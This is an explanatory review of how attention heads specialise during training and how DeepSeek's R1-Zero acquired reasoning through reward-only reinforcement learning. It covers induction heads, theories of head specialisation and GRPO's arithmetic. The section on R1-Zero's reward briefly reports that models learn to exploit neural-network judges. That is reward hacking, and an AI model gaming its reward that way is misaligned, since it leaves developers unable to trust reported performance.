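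The loss changes continuously, so the objection by Schaeffer and colleagues about harsh scoring doesn't apply to this jump. The changes in individual predictions are also consistent with models learning to repeat patterns from earlier in the text. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, models got better during the window at completing "Dursleys", which had occurred before. They got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because both earlier uses of "Mrs" had preceded "Dursley".

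How strongly this establishes a cause depends on the size of the model. The two changes occur together in models of many sizes, but that evidence is correlational. For the large models, the researchers had only 15 snapshots of training, so the changes could appear simultaneous when they weren't. Something else might also have caused both. For example, the models might have learned at that point to combine information across layers in general, which would help induction heads and other mechanisms.

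To go beyond timing, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each key also contained some of the previous token's key:

new key at position j = a · (key at j) + (1 − a) · (key at j − 1)

Each head learned its own value of a, between 0 and 1. With this change, a single layer is enough for induction. One-layer models, which had previously gained little in-context learning, now gained much more, and deeper models gained it earlier. Designers can therefore influence which specialised heads form and when, even though they don't assign each head its job.

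The strongest evidence comes from ablation. In small models with only attention layers, switching off the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning. In small models that also have feed-forward networks, ablations clearly show that induction heads contribute to in-context learning, but Olsson and colleagues rate the evidence that they account for most of it as medium. They did not ablate their full-scale models, so the evidence for those is mainly correlational.

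### Interfering while the model learns

Removing a head from a finished model shows whether the model relies on it now, but not whether the model needed it in order to learn. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, investigated this for grammar by training BERT models with an extra term in the loss:

loss = prediction loss + λ · Σ (attention between grammatically related words)

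The sum adds up the largest attention weight between each pair of grammatically related words. A positive λ penalises this attention, and a negative λ rewards it.

In ordinary BERT models, the loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 training steps. Attention to grammatical neighbours rose abruptly at the start of this drop. Accuracy on difficult grammar, tested with pairs of sentences of which only one is acceptable, jumped only afterwards. Both jumps also appeared with continuous measures.

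Suppressing grammatical attention throughout training prevented the later jump in grammatical ability and made the models worse at predicting words. This is better causal evidence than a correlation or a late ablation. It still doesn't show that the model needs separate specialist heads, because the penalty applied to grammatical attention in general. A model that can hardly attend from a verb to its object may lack the information it needs, however its heads divide the work.

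Rewarding grammatical attention throughout training helped at first but made the final models worse. Suppressing it only for the first 3,000 steps improved the models, although the benefit was no longer significant after longer training. Chen and colleagues think that grammatical attention is a simple strategy that competes with other useful ones, and that a model can settle on it too early. If they are right, rewarding a structure during training can harm a model even when the structure is necessary for an ability. This is a problem for anyone who wants to set attention patterns by hand.

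### Watching heads diverge

*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) tracks every head in a small two-layer model through training. The coefficient measures roughly how precisely a head's parameters must be set to keep the loss low. It is high for a head that has memorised many phrases and low for one that follows a simple rule, such as induction or matching brackets.

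The heads' curves were similar at the start and then separated. When Wang and colleagues grouped the curves by shape alone, the groups matched the types of head they had identified from behaviour, such as previous-token heads, induction heads and heads that store common phrases. The model's two induction heads had nearly identical final scores on general text, but one scored much higher than the other on code. Ablating that head did the most damage to predictions of repeated patterns with punctuation and special characters, so it had apparently specialised further. The researchers acknowledge that they can't guarantee the coefficient is accurate in transformers. The ablations are a useful check, but the model was tiny and had no feed-forward networks.

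*How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* approaches the question mathematically. In it, Im, Oh and colleagues (2026) derive what the parameters of an attention-only model should look like early in training, given the statistics of its text. After s steps of size η, the matrix that produces the model's predictions is approximately s·η·B, where the entry of B for token i followed by token j is

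P(i) · P(j | i) − P(i) / N

P(i) is the frequency of token i, P(j | i) is how often token j follows it, and N is the number of tokens on the model's list. Suppose "bird" makes up 0.1 per cent of the text, "flew" follows it 5 per cent of the time, and the list has 10,000 tokens. The entry is then about 0.00005, which raises the probability of "flew" after "bird". For a token that never follows "bird", the entry is slightly negative.

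The matrix that controls attention has a more complicated formula, but it too combines statistics of the text: which tokens follow each other, can replace each other, and occur in the same contexts. Im and colleagues found that the matrices of a model trained on natural language closely matched these predictions. In the theory, the architecture determines which combination of statistics each matrix contains, and the values come from the text. The result can't explain why heads differ, because the model has only one attention pattern per layer. It does explain how attention first gets its content from the training text, without a designer specifying it.

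### Emergent reasoning, designed heads?

In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write of neural networks in general that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". The evidence on attention heads supports this. Like reasoning, their specialisation is learned within limits that people set.

Induction heads may be the better example of emergence. Nobody programmed them, and a network with random parameters doesn't contain them. They appear abruptly during training, even on a continuous measure. In small models, a description of two heads working together predicts what the network will do with a repeated sequence, and ablating the heads removes the effect. This comes close to the evidence of a new mechanism that Krakauer and colleagues ask for. Researchers need much more than a model's written steps to make the same case for reasoning.

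In the experiment with modified keys, a small design change made induction heads form earlier. This partly supports the argument that the transformer's designers made these heads almost inevitable by giving the model two layers of attention and repetitive text. But a design can make a result likely without building it in. Vaswani and colleagues designed their attention heads for translation, five years before Olsson and colleagues described the sudden formation of induction heads.

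Developers deliberately put reasoning into Olmo 3's training data and R1-Zero's prompt template, whereas the repeated names and phrases that encourage induction heads occur in ordinary text anyway. On this comparison, reasoning had much more direct and deliberate help than the heads did, even though people usually call reasoning emergent and the heads designed.

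## Why do identical heads come to do different jobs?

Heads in the same layer initially differ only in their random weights, which contain no information about verbs or names. The training objective also has no term for dividing the work. We therefore have to explain how the heads come to do different jobs and why those differences are useful.

### Why equal heads stay equal

If we swap all the parameters of two heads in a layer, including each head's share of the output matrix, the layer's output doesn't change, because the layer adds the same contributions in a different order. Physicists call this permutation symmetry.

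Two heads with exactly equal parameters also have equal gradients, so each training step changes both by the same amount. They stay identical throughout training unless the software treats them differently, for example by randomly switching off parts of one and not the other.

*Specialization of softmax attention heads* (Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) proves a related result for a simplified attention layer. If all the heads match the useful features of the data equally well, gradient descent on the average loss keeps the match equal. The heads can separate only through randomness in the starting weights or in the choice of training examples. The choice of examples can't separate exact copies, though, because both copies process the same examples.

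An example with two numbers shows how a small difference can grow. Let a and b stand for two heads, and let the loss be (ab + 1)². Swapping a and b doesn't affect the loss, which is zero when one is 1 and the other is −1. If both start at 0.5, they shrink together towards 0, where the loss is 1, and stay there. If b starts at 0.49 instead, one training step of size 0.1 takes a to 0.378 and b to about 0.366. Both numbers have shrunk, but the gap between them has grown by a quarter. The gap keeps growing until a is close to 1 and b is close to −1.

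The tiny initial difference determines which of the two numbers becomes positive, but the loss makes them end up with opposite signs. In a real model, the loss depends on the training data.

### A task that suits two different heads

Sagitova and colleagues followed the same process through training in an attention layer simple enough to analyse mathematically. Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Attention Head Specialization*, used nearly the same model to study how much data heads need before they specialise.

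Each example is a sequence of tokens, and each token is a list of D random numbers. One token, at a random position, also contains a signal, and the layer has to return that token. The signal is a mixture of a few hidden directions, called features. The features are the same in every sequence, but their proportions can vary.

Each head is a single learned direction, a list of D numbers. The head scores each token by how closely the token lines up with this direction, and softmax turns the scores into weights. The layer then averages the heads' outputs. It has no value matrices or feed-forward networks, so it can succeed only by attending to the right token.

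The most instructive version has two features and two heads. The first feature always appears in the signal with the same sign, so any head can use it. The second has a plus sign in half of the sequences and a minus sign in the other half. A head that lines up with the plus version gives the right token a high score when the sign is plus and a low score when it is minus.

An idealised calculation that leaves out the constant feature and uses sequences of ten tokens shows why two different heads help. In this calculation, a head tuned to one sign puts all its weight on the right token when the sign matches, and otherwise spreads it evenly over the other nine. The error is half the sum of the squared differences between the averaged weights and the ideal ones, which are 1 for the right token and 0 for the others.

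| What the two heads do | Weight on the right token | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Both attend evenly to every token | 10% | 0.45 |
| Both match the plus sign | 100% in half of the sequences, 0% in the rest | 0.28 |
| One matches plus, the other minus | 50% in every sequence | 0.14 |

A layer with only one head could do no better than the middle row. The last two rows have the same average weight on the right token, but squaring makes one complete miss count more than two half misses combined.

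To measure specialisation, Catteau and colleagues calculate the overlap between each head h and each feature f:

overlap(h, f) = (direction of head h · direction of feature f) / D

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. An overlap of zero means the head doesn't respond to the feature. The heads count as specialised if their overlaps with the features differ. In this example, specialised heads have equal overlaps with the constant feature and opposite overlaps with the flipping one.

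### How much data the heads need

The important quantity is α = N/D, the number of training sequences (N) per parameter in a head (D). If each token is a vector of 2,000 numbers, each head has 2,000 parameters, so α = 3 means 6,000 training sequences.

A model that trains for longer usually also processes more data, so the effects of training time and data are hard to separate. Catteau and colleagues therefore fixed the dataset and asked which parameters minimise the training loss on it, regardless of how they might be reached. Their loss includes regularisation, a penalty on large weights.

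The heads' behaviour changes at an exact threshold in α. Below it, both heads use only the constant feature and have the same attention pattern. Above it, one head moves towards the plus version of the flipping feature and the other towards the minus version, and the layer finds the right token more reliably.

The heads' overlaps with the flipping feature grow continuously from zero at this threshold, so the error curve has a kink there but no jump. A model just past the threshold performs hardly any better than one just before it, which complicates the idea of abrupt emergence. The threshold is also exact only in the limit of very large N and D.

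Catteau and colleagues tested the theory by training real attention layers, ten times for each setting. They started every head at right angles to the hidden features, so the starting weights contained no information about them. The trained heads still aligned with the features as predicted, so their specialised directions must have come from the data.

In another version of the task, the weight of each feature varies randomly around zero, and the variance ν of that weight measures how strong the feature is. With very little data, the layer recovers no features, and its error on new sequences rises at first because the layer fits noise. As the dataset grows, the heads learn the strongest feature first and then, at a higher threshold, the next strongest. If two features are equally strong, the heads learn them at the same threshold.

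A statistical calculation helps to explain this order. Imagine an ideal statistician who knows how the sequences were made but not what the hidden features are. For this version of the task, Catteau and colleagues show that the statistician could begin to detect a feature only when

α > 1/ν²

Halving a feature's strength therefore quadruples the data required. With tokens of 4,000 numbers and features of strength 5 and 4, the ideal method needs 160 sequences to detect the stronger feature and 250 to detect the weaker one. The attention layer needs more data, but since even the ideal method detects the stronger feature first, this order doesn't depend on gradient descent.

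### Heads that differ without specialising

With weak regularisation, the two heads in the flipping example can come to differ before either has learned the flipping feature:

| Situation | Overlap with the constant feature | Overlap with the flipping feature | Are the heads different? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little data | Equal | None | No |
| More data, weak regularisation | Equal | None | Yes |
| Enough data | Equal | Opposite | Yes |

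In the middle row, the heads have fitted different chance patterns in the training sample. Both still use the constant feature, and the difference between them doesn't help with new sequences. It can even delay useful specialisation, so the heads need more data to learn the flipping feature.

A researcher who compared only the attention patterns of these heads might mistake their differences for specialisation. To avoid this mistake, researchers need to compare a head with some structure that exists outside the training sample, or measure how ablating the head affects predictions on new data, as was done in the studies of grammar in BERT and of pruning in translation models.

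The theory is also least secure in this middle phase. Catteau and colleagues derived their equations with the replica method, a technique from statistical physics, and assumed replica symmetry, which means roughly that the best solutions for a given dataset all resemble one another to the same degree and don't fall into separate families. Mathematicians have proved this for simpler, bowl-shaped losses, but haven't proved it for this model. Catteau and colleagues say the assumption needs particular scrutiny when regularisation is weak, although their simulations agreed with it there too.

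### A threshold in BERT

Real text has no planted features, so Catteau and colleagues used grammar instead. They trained BERT-Small, which has four layers of eight heads, on between 1,000 and 60,000 sequences of 128 tokens. They trained it five times at each dataset size, with different random seeds. They hid the same words on every pass, because hiding different ones would in effect have created new data.

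They then tested the models on 1,000 annotated newspaper sentences, much as Clark and colleagues had tested BERT. They measured the unlabelled attachment score, which is the share of words whose strongest attention link, in the best single head, is to their grammatical parent, such as the verb a subject depends on.

The score rose sharply and the prediction error changed abruptly over the same limited range of dataset sizes. Models with too little data began to overfit early and never had the sudden rise in grammatical attention that models with more data had during training. Lack of training wasn't the cause, because every model could train for up to 10,000 steps, or about 43 passes through the largest dataset.

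Catteau and colleagues consider this strong support for their theory. It is good evidence that grammatical heads need a minimum amount of data, but weaker evidence that heads divide the work as the theory describes. The overall score uses only the best head, so it could rise even if the other heads did nothing new. The researchers also scored the four most common grammatical relations separately, allowing a different head for each. These scores all rose at about the same dataset size, whereas the theory predicts a series of thresholds for features of different strength. The four relations may be about equally easy to detect, but the experiment doesn't test this.

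The theory describes models at the minimum of the training loss, but Catteau and colleagues used each model at the point in training where its error on separate text was lowest. They acknowledge that the critical dataset size therefore depends partly on the learning rate.

The predicted series appeared in an artificial prediction task where the next token depended on three groups of earlier positions, some more informative than others. With more training data, a transformer used more of the groups, starting with the most informative. This is a useful check because the model was predicting the next token, as language models do. However, the researchers had built the order of importance into the data.

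### Why specialisation can look sudden

Sagitova and colleagues followed the heads through training with a steady supply of new examples. In a simulation where each token was a list of 10,000 numbers, both heads began to learn the constant feature at about time 1, in the study's units. They hardly differed until about time 10, then quickly moved apart along the flipping feature.

They had been separating all along, but the difference was too small to see. Early in training, the overlap with the flipping feature grows exponentially:

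overlap at time t = overlap at the start · e^(Ct)

C measures how steeply the loss curves downwards in the direction of that feature. The starting overlap comes from chance and is roughly 1/√D, so the waiting time is about ln(√D)/C. This grows slowly with D, and is only one and a half times as long for tokens of a million numbers as for tokens of 10,000. On a graph of the loss, the heads seem to do nothing for a long time and then specialise suddenly, although the same process continues throughout.

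Stronger features have a larger C, so the heads learn them sooner. Catteau and colleagues found that C also determines the data threshold. If regularisation is strong and the starting weights are very small, both the threshold and the waiting time, suitably rescaled, equal 1/C. In this model, a feature with a smaller C therefore takes longer to learn and needs more data. They warn that other sudden changes in training may come only from the way the model learns and have no matching data threshold.

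The starting weights also affect how heads first divide up the features. In some of the eight-head runs by Sagitova and colleagues, too many heads initially moved towards the same side of a feature. The loss then pushed some of them to the other side, and the final split was even.

How cleanly heads divide the work also depends on the formula designers choose for the attention weights. Ordinary softmax makes each head's weights add up to 1, so a head that doesn't match the signal in a given sequence still adds noise to the average. Sagitova and colleagues tried a version in which all the heads share one total, so that a poorly matching head contributes little. With this change, heads tended to learn one feature each, whereas ordinary softmax heads learned combinations of features. When the signal was images of handwritten digits, heads with the shared total each learned a recognisable digit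 pattern, while ordinary heads learned blends of several digits.

All of this comes from a one-layer model where each head has a single direction and the layer only averages the heads' outputs. Heads in a language model can also change the information they copy, and they can build on the output of earlier layers.

### Heads that change jobs

Wang and colleagues followed heads through training with the refined local learning coefficient, which measures how precisely a head's weights must be set. The coefficient depends on the volume of weight settings, near the head's current ones, that raise the loss by less than a small amount t while the rest of the model stays fixed. When t is halved, this volume shrinks, and the coefficient is the number of times the volume halves. If the volume falls to an eighth, the coefficient is 3.

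Researchers can't measure this volume directly in a transformer, so they estimate the coefficient by randomly nudging the head's weights and averaging how much the loss rises. The estimate assumes the model has reached a minimum of the loss, which is rarely true during training. Wang and colleagues therefore trust the ranking of the heads more than the exact values.

Wang and colleagues measured how much information about simple phrases each head stored by calculating its coefficient on text generated by a one-layer transformer, which can predict only such phrases. At first, the heads' coefficients on this text were close to those on ordinary text. Around the time when previous-token heads formed, they began to drop relative to those on ordinary text. Wang and colleagues interpret this as heads losing information about simple phrases relative to everything else they stored. Some heads that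 had helped to predict simple phrases early in training had become previous-token or induction heads by the end.

### When the order of the data matters

In the flipping-signal example, chance determines which head takes which sign, but the data determine what the two jobs are. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (Urdshals and Urdshals, 2025) reports a case where the jobs themselves depend on the model's earlier training.

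Researchers trained a one-layer transformer with two heads to sort lists of ten different numbers between 0 and 50. After writing 14, for example, the model has to find the smallest number in the list that is larger than 14. It learned to sort within a few hundred steps, while both heads were still copying overlapping ranges of numbers. Later, the heads divided the numbers into separate ranges, and each head handled its own. The local learning coefficient of the whole model fell during this change, which suggests that the divided arrangement was simpler. The heads also divided the numbers when the researchers removed the penalty on large weights, though less cleanly.

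The heads' final arrangement depended on the gaps between neighbouring numbers in the sorted lists. In the original data the average gap was about 4.7, and the heads split the numbers between them. Urdshals and Urdshals then removed many of the widely spaced lists, which lowered the average gap to 2.2 and made the gaps less varied. In a model trained on the remaining lists, the heads split the numbers at first, but later one head copied the whole range while the other attended to the same numbers and counteracted the copying, which is called copy-suppression. Ablating the suppressing head didn't change the model's accuracy, but it made the model slightly less confident in its answers.

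The variation in the gaps mattered separately from their average size. Among datasets with similar averages, those with the least varied gaps produced models in which one head was practically switched off. More variation led to copy-suppression, and still more led to splitting. A second head with its own range seems to be useful only if the lists are varied enough. The task and the architecture were the same each time, so the statistics of the lists explain these differences.

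A model's organisation depended on the order in which it received the data, as well as on the data themselves. A model that had split the numbers between its heads switched to copy-suppression when the researchers trained it further on the closely spaced lists. But a model that had learned copy-suppression kept it when they trained it further on the original lists, although a new model trained on those lists would have split the numbers.

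Urdshals and Urdshals suggest that a head can switch to suppression more easily than it can switch back. Its range can shrink gradually to nothing, at which point the head switches to suppression, but there may be no equally gradual way back. The copy-suppression model also has a lower local learning coefficient, which means that many nearby settings of its weights work almost equally well, and it may be hard for training to leave such a region.

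The researchers tested only three random seeds for their standard model, and longer retraining might eventually have reversed the change. Language models also train on different kinds of data in succession, so their heads could also depend on the order of the stages. To find out, researchers would have to train the same model on the same data in a different order and compare the heads.

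## What happened when DeepSeek rewarded only correct answers?

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, without first training it to imitate written examples of reasoning. Researchers call this zero-RL, and the Olmo 3 developers later used it to train their RL-Zero model.

DeepSeek first described the experiment in *DeepSeek-R1* in January 2025. That September, *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the team described the model in less human terms and said more about its training data in response to reviewers' comments.

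### The template, the reward and the problems

The base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek had already trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens of text, mostly Chinese and English.

DeepSeek placed every problem inside the same short template. It describes an assistant that first thinks about the reasoning process "in the mind" and then gives the user an answer, with separate tags around the two parts. The template doesn't mention checking the work or trying a second method. The researchers left such instructions out on purpose to see what the model would do without them.

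The reward had two parts with equal weight:

reward = accuracy + format

For a maths problem, a program compared the final answer with the known one and gave a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For programming problems, it ran the model's code on test cases. DeepSeek also rewarded the model for putting its reasoning between specified tags, so the reward wasn't only for correct answers. The researchers didn't use another neural network to judge the answers, since they had found that models learn to exploit such judges. They also tried rewarding individual steps and searching through possible solutions, but gave up on both.

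The revised text of *DeepSeek-R1* lists 26,000 maths problems, 25,000 programming problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems. DeepSeek excluded mathematical proofs because a program can't easily check them. This list may not match R1-Zero's training set exactly. The model trained for 10,400 steps with 32 questions per step, which the researchers describe as 1.6 passes through the data. That implies a training set of about 208,000 questions, more than twice the 88,000 listed. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an independent study of the models, describes the sources of the data as unknown.

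### How GRPO compares answers

R1-Zero learned through group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. For each question, the model sampled 16 answers, and the algorithm compared each answer's reward r with the rewards of the whole group:

A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

The result, A, is called the advantage. Answers with a positive advantage become more probable and answers with a negative one become less probable.

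Take a smaller group of eight answers, two of them right, and ignore the format reward. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each right answer gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. Other groups of eight give these values:

| Right answers in the group | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
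|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

GRPO strongly reinforces a rare success, but if every answer in a group fails, every reward equals the mean and the group gives no signal about how to solve the problem. A model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts will have at least one success in about 15 per cent of its groups of 16. If it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, that falls to about one group in 600. Like plain reinforcement learning, GRPO therefore needs a base model that already succeeds some of the time.

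The format reward is a partial exception. If all eight answers are wrong but four use the tags properly, those four get an advantage of +1 and the other four get −1. The model can learn the layout from this group, but not any mathematics.

GRPO also limits how far each update can go. It maximises the group's average of

min(ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A) − β·D

where ρ is the answer's new probability divided by its old one. The clip function replaces any ρ outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest end of that range. Once a right answer has become sufficiently more probable, raising its probability further in the same update brings no benefit. D measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy, and β sets the penalty for moving. DeepSeek set β to only 0.001 and replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps, so R1-Zero could drift a long way from its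 base over the whole run.

PPO, an older algorithm, trains a second network to predict the final reward from an unfinished answer. The DeepSeek researchers point out that this is especially hard if the model may later revise what it has written. They also say that PPO's usual penalty for drifting from a reference model accumulates over the tokens of an answer, which may keep answers short. They used GRPO instead, which removed this possible obstacle to longer reasoning.

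### Higher scores and longer answers

During training, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, the high-school competition on which OpenAI had tested o1, rose from 15.6 per cent to 71.0 per cent according to the January version of *DeepSeek-R1*, or 77.9 per cent according to Guo and colleagues. In both versions, taking a majority vote over several answers raises the final score to 86.7 per cent.

The model could have seen some of these problems before. DeepSeek removed pretraining text that shared ten-word sequences with test questions, but acknowledges that this can't catch paraphrases. A Chinese mathematics olympiad held after the base model's training data ended is a better test. R1-Zero solved 88.1 per cent of its problems, compared with 43.2 per cent for DeepSeek-V3, a conversational model built from the same base. Memorised solutions are therefore unlikely to explain most of the improvement.

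Much of the gain came on hard problems. On MATH, a set of competition problems in five levels of difficulty, accuracy on the first three levels quickly reached 90 to 95 per cent and stayed there. On the hardest level, it rose from about 55 to 90 per cent. Since the model began with about 55 per cent accuracy on that level, GRPO could reinforce many correct answers from the start.

Answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. DeepSeek didn't reward length itself, but if longer answers are right more often, they get positive advantages more often, and training makes them more common. DeepSeek also initially cut answers off at 32,768 tokens, then doubled the limit to 65,536 at step 8,200. The revised *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the higher limit made both the score and the answer length jump at that step. Guo and colleagues therefore go too far when they attribute the growth only to "intrinsic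 adaptation rather than external modifications".

R1-Zero also developed faults. It mixed English and Chinese within a single answer, and its reasoning was often hard to read. It scored 46.6 per cent on a test of following instructions, below the base model's 58.6. The reward didn't measure readability or obedience to detailed instructions, so training did nothing to preserve them. These faults are good evidence that the researchers hadn't scripted the reasoning, because anyone scripting it would probably have avoided them.

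DeepSeek addressed R1-Zero's faults in R1, the model it built for the public. Human annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a more conversational style, and a language model rewrote more examples to match. DeepSeek trained R1 on these examples before applying reinforcement learning. R1 often writes "I", whereas R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid first-person pronouns. DeepSeek's researchers caution that R1's vivid style mainly reflects heuristics they engineered. That style is therefore weak evidence of what rewards produce on their own.

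### The "aha moment"

The most famous part of the experiment is an answer from the middle of R1-Zero's training. The problem asks for the sum of the real solutions of

√(a − √(a + x)) = x

where a is greater than 1. The model squares both sides, rearranges, squares again and gets

x⁴ − 2ax² − x + (a² − a) = 0

After a passage that DeepSeek omits, the model writes, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then writes that it will re-evaluate the problem step by step, returns to the original equation and squares both sides again.

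In the January version, the researchers describe this as the model learning to think longer about a problem by reconsidering its first approach. They call it an "aha moment" for both the model and themselves.

The published excerpt shows the model reconsidering its work but not correcting a mistake. The fourth-degree equation is right. It factors into (x² + x + 1 − a)(x² − x − a) = 0, and only one of its solutions, x = (√(4a − 3) − 1)/2, also satisfies the original equation. In the excerpt, the model finds neither the factors nor the answer. It starts the same calculation again, and the text stops as it considers squaring a second time. The omitted passage may contain a mistake that the model noticed, and the rest of the answer may correct it, but readers can't tell. A model can also write "aha" without having had an insight, because the word is common in its training text.

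### Was the change sudden?

A single answer can't show when a habit began, so Guo and colleagues characterise the aha moment as a sudden increase in the use of the word "wait" during training. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1* gives two sets of counts.

Three experts chose ten words that suggest reflection, including "wait", "mistake", "verify", "check" and "but". The total count of these words rose gradually during training, to between five and seven times its initial level. One of these words, "wait", was almost absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000.

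The broader count is the better measure of reflection, and it didn't jump. It may still overstate the change, because the answers were also getting longer. If an answer grows from 500 tokens to 3,000 and contains "but" six times instead of once, the model is using the word at the same rate per token. "But" and "however" can also appear when the model isn't reconsidering anything.

The spike in "wait" came around the time DeepSeek doubled the length limit. The longer limit may have made reconsidering worthwhile, since an answer cut off before its final result can't earn the accuracy reward. The habit may also have been about to spread anyway. To separate these explanations, DeepSeek would have had to continue training a second copy of the model with the old limit and compare the two.

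Replications with smaller models also give little evidence of a single moment of discovery. In *Logic-RL*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a model on logic puzzles and found that it used reflective words steadily more often during training. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) applied zero-RL to ten base models and found that patterns varied between them. Longer answers didn't always include more checking, so length isn't a reliable measure of self-correction.

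These results cast doubt on the claim that the change was sudden, though they don't rule out a real jump in one particular model. As with the small transformers that learned addition, a single training run can't show how often a jump would occur with other random seeds.

### A trillion parameters

Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), at Ant Group and three Chinese universities, ran a still larger test of zero-RL. In *Ring-Zero*, they trained a trillion-parameter model without any reasoning examples written or annotated by people. They report that it learned from fewer samples and scored higher than a 104-billion-parameter version. It also developed a human-like tone and structured formatting, checked its own work and followed several lines of reasoning in parallel. The researchers describe these behaviours as spontaneous and say they make hand-crafted heuristics redundant.

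The length of the reasoning is hard to call "spontaneous", given Tang and colleagues' training method. Base models tend to give short answers, so the team chose a loss that explicitly encourages long ones. It sums the terms for every token without dividing by the length of the answer, so with equal advantages, a correct answer of 4,000 tokens contributes four times as many terms to the update as one of 1,000. The team also raised the length limit in stages.

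The answers eventually became too long and repetitive, and training became unstable. The researchers selected the shortest correct answer to each question, had the model remove redundant parts, and fine-tuned the original base model on the shortened answers. In the next stage of reinforcement learning, they divided each answer's contribution by its length to keep answers from growing out of control again. The researchers therefore adjusted the length of the reasoning in both directions. Checking is more likely to have arisen spontaneously, because the loss doesn't reward checking as such.

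Tang and colleagues also argue that standard algorithms such as GRPO implicitly favour long answers. If they are right, R1-Zero's answers may have grown longer partly because of the algorithm, and not because thinking longer helped.

They divide training into a "discovery" phase, which expands the range of problems the model can solve, and a longer "sharpening" phase, which makes it more reliable within that range. But they describe discovery as unlocking "dormant pathways", and say their first stage amplifies reasoning tokens that the base model gives very low probabilities. On this description, even discovery starts from something the base model can occasionally produce.

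### Which senses of "emergent" fit R1-Zero?

The experiment best supports the claim that nobody programmed the reasoning strategies in. DeepSeek made many decisions about the training, but it left important parts of the behaviour open:

| | What DeepSeek designed | What it left to training |
|---|---|---|
| Template | Reasoning comes first, then the answer, with tags around each | The steps in the reasoning |
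| Reward | Points for a correct answer and for the tags | Whether to check the work or try another method |
| Problems | Questions whose answers a program can check | Which method to use for each problem |
| Algorithm | GRPO, with 16 answers per question | Which kinds of answer succeed often enough to spread |
| Length limit | 32,768 tokens, later 65,536 | How much of that space to use |

The experiment can't show that the strategies were new. DeepSeek's researchers say that the base model's training text contained a lot of mathematics and code and exposed the model to "a significant volume of reasoning trace data". That text came only from web pages and e-books, but some of the pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. The researchers say this exposure let the base model produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning could then pick out the good ones. Guo and colleagues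 conclude that pretrained models have substantial potential for complex reasoning. Some base models also reflect on their answers before any reinforcement learning.

As a check, DeepSeek applied zero-RL to Qwen2-Math-7B, an Alibaba model released in August 2024, a month before o1, so its training data couldn't have contained output from o1 or later reasoning models. After about 10,000 updates, the model scored 22.3 per cent on the 2024 AIME and 18.1 per cent on the 2025 exam, while Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version scored 7.9 and 4.6 per cent. This is good evidence that zero-RL doesn't need a base model trained on a reasoning model's output. It doesn't show that the strategies were new, because people checked their work and started again in writing long before o1, and the training data of a mathematics model would have included many examples.

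The starting model mattered. In DeepSeek's early experiments, models with 7 and 16 billion parameters failed to improve meaningfully on the AIME. Their answers got longer but tended to be repetitive. Models with 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters did improve. DeepSeek concluded that zero-RL needs a large enough model, but Qwen2-Math-7B improved with only 7 billion parameters. Its specialised mathematical training may have made up for its size. That would fit the requirement that a base model sometimes succeed before GRPO can help it.

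The experiment provides no evidence about whether R1-Zero reasons with a new internal mechanism. Scores, answer lengths and word counts describe the model's output, and training could change all three by making existing circuits more active. DeepSeek released R1-Zero's parameters, so other researchers can study its internal workings.

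## Where does self-correction come from?

R1-Zero used more reflective words, such as "wait", as training went on, but word counts can't show where self-correction came from. Rewards may have taught the model to correct itself, or it may have already learned this from its training text and rewards only made it more frequent. The model can also write "wait" without rechecking anything, so the word and the behaviour may have different origins.

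### Training correction on purpose

In 2023, language models were bad at correcting themselves unaided. Huang and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked models to review their own answers to reasoning questions without telling them whether the answers were right. The reviews generally failed to raise accuracy and sometimes lowered it, because the models also changed right answers to wrong ones. Some earlier studies had found gains, but they used the correct answer to decide when the model should stop revising, and a model wouldn't normally have that help.

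In 2024, Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced SCoRe, which trains self-correction directly. The model answers each question twice, and reinforcement learning improves the second attempt. If the reward depends only on correct answers, the model can learn to get the first attempt right and then repeat it. To prevent this, the researchers first trained the model to improve its second attempt while keeping the first close to the original model's output. They then added a bonus for turning a wrong answer into a right one. Self-correction improved on maths and programming problems, but SCoRe can't show that self-correction arises by itself, because the reward explicitly favoured it. R1-Zero's reward had no such bonus, which is why its apparent self-correction attracted so much attention.

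### Tracing the word "wait"

In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of "wait", the best-known revision marker. They counted how often 120 finished models wrote it, mostly in solutions to MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. For some open models, they also sampled versions saved earlier in training. They treated fewer than one "wait" per 20,000 tokens as near absence.

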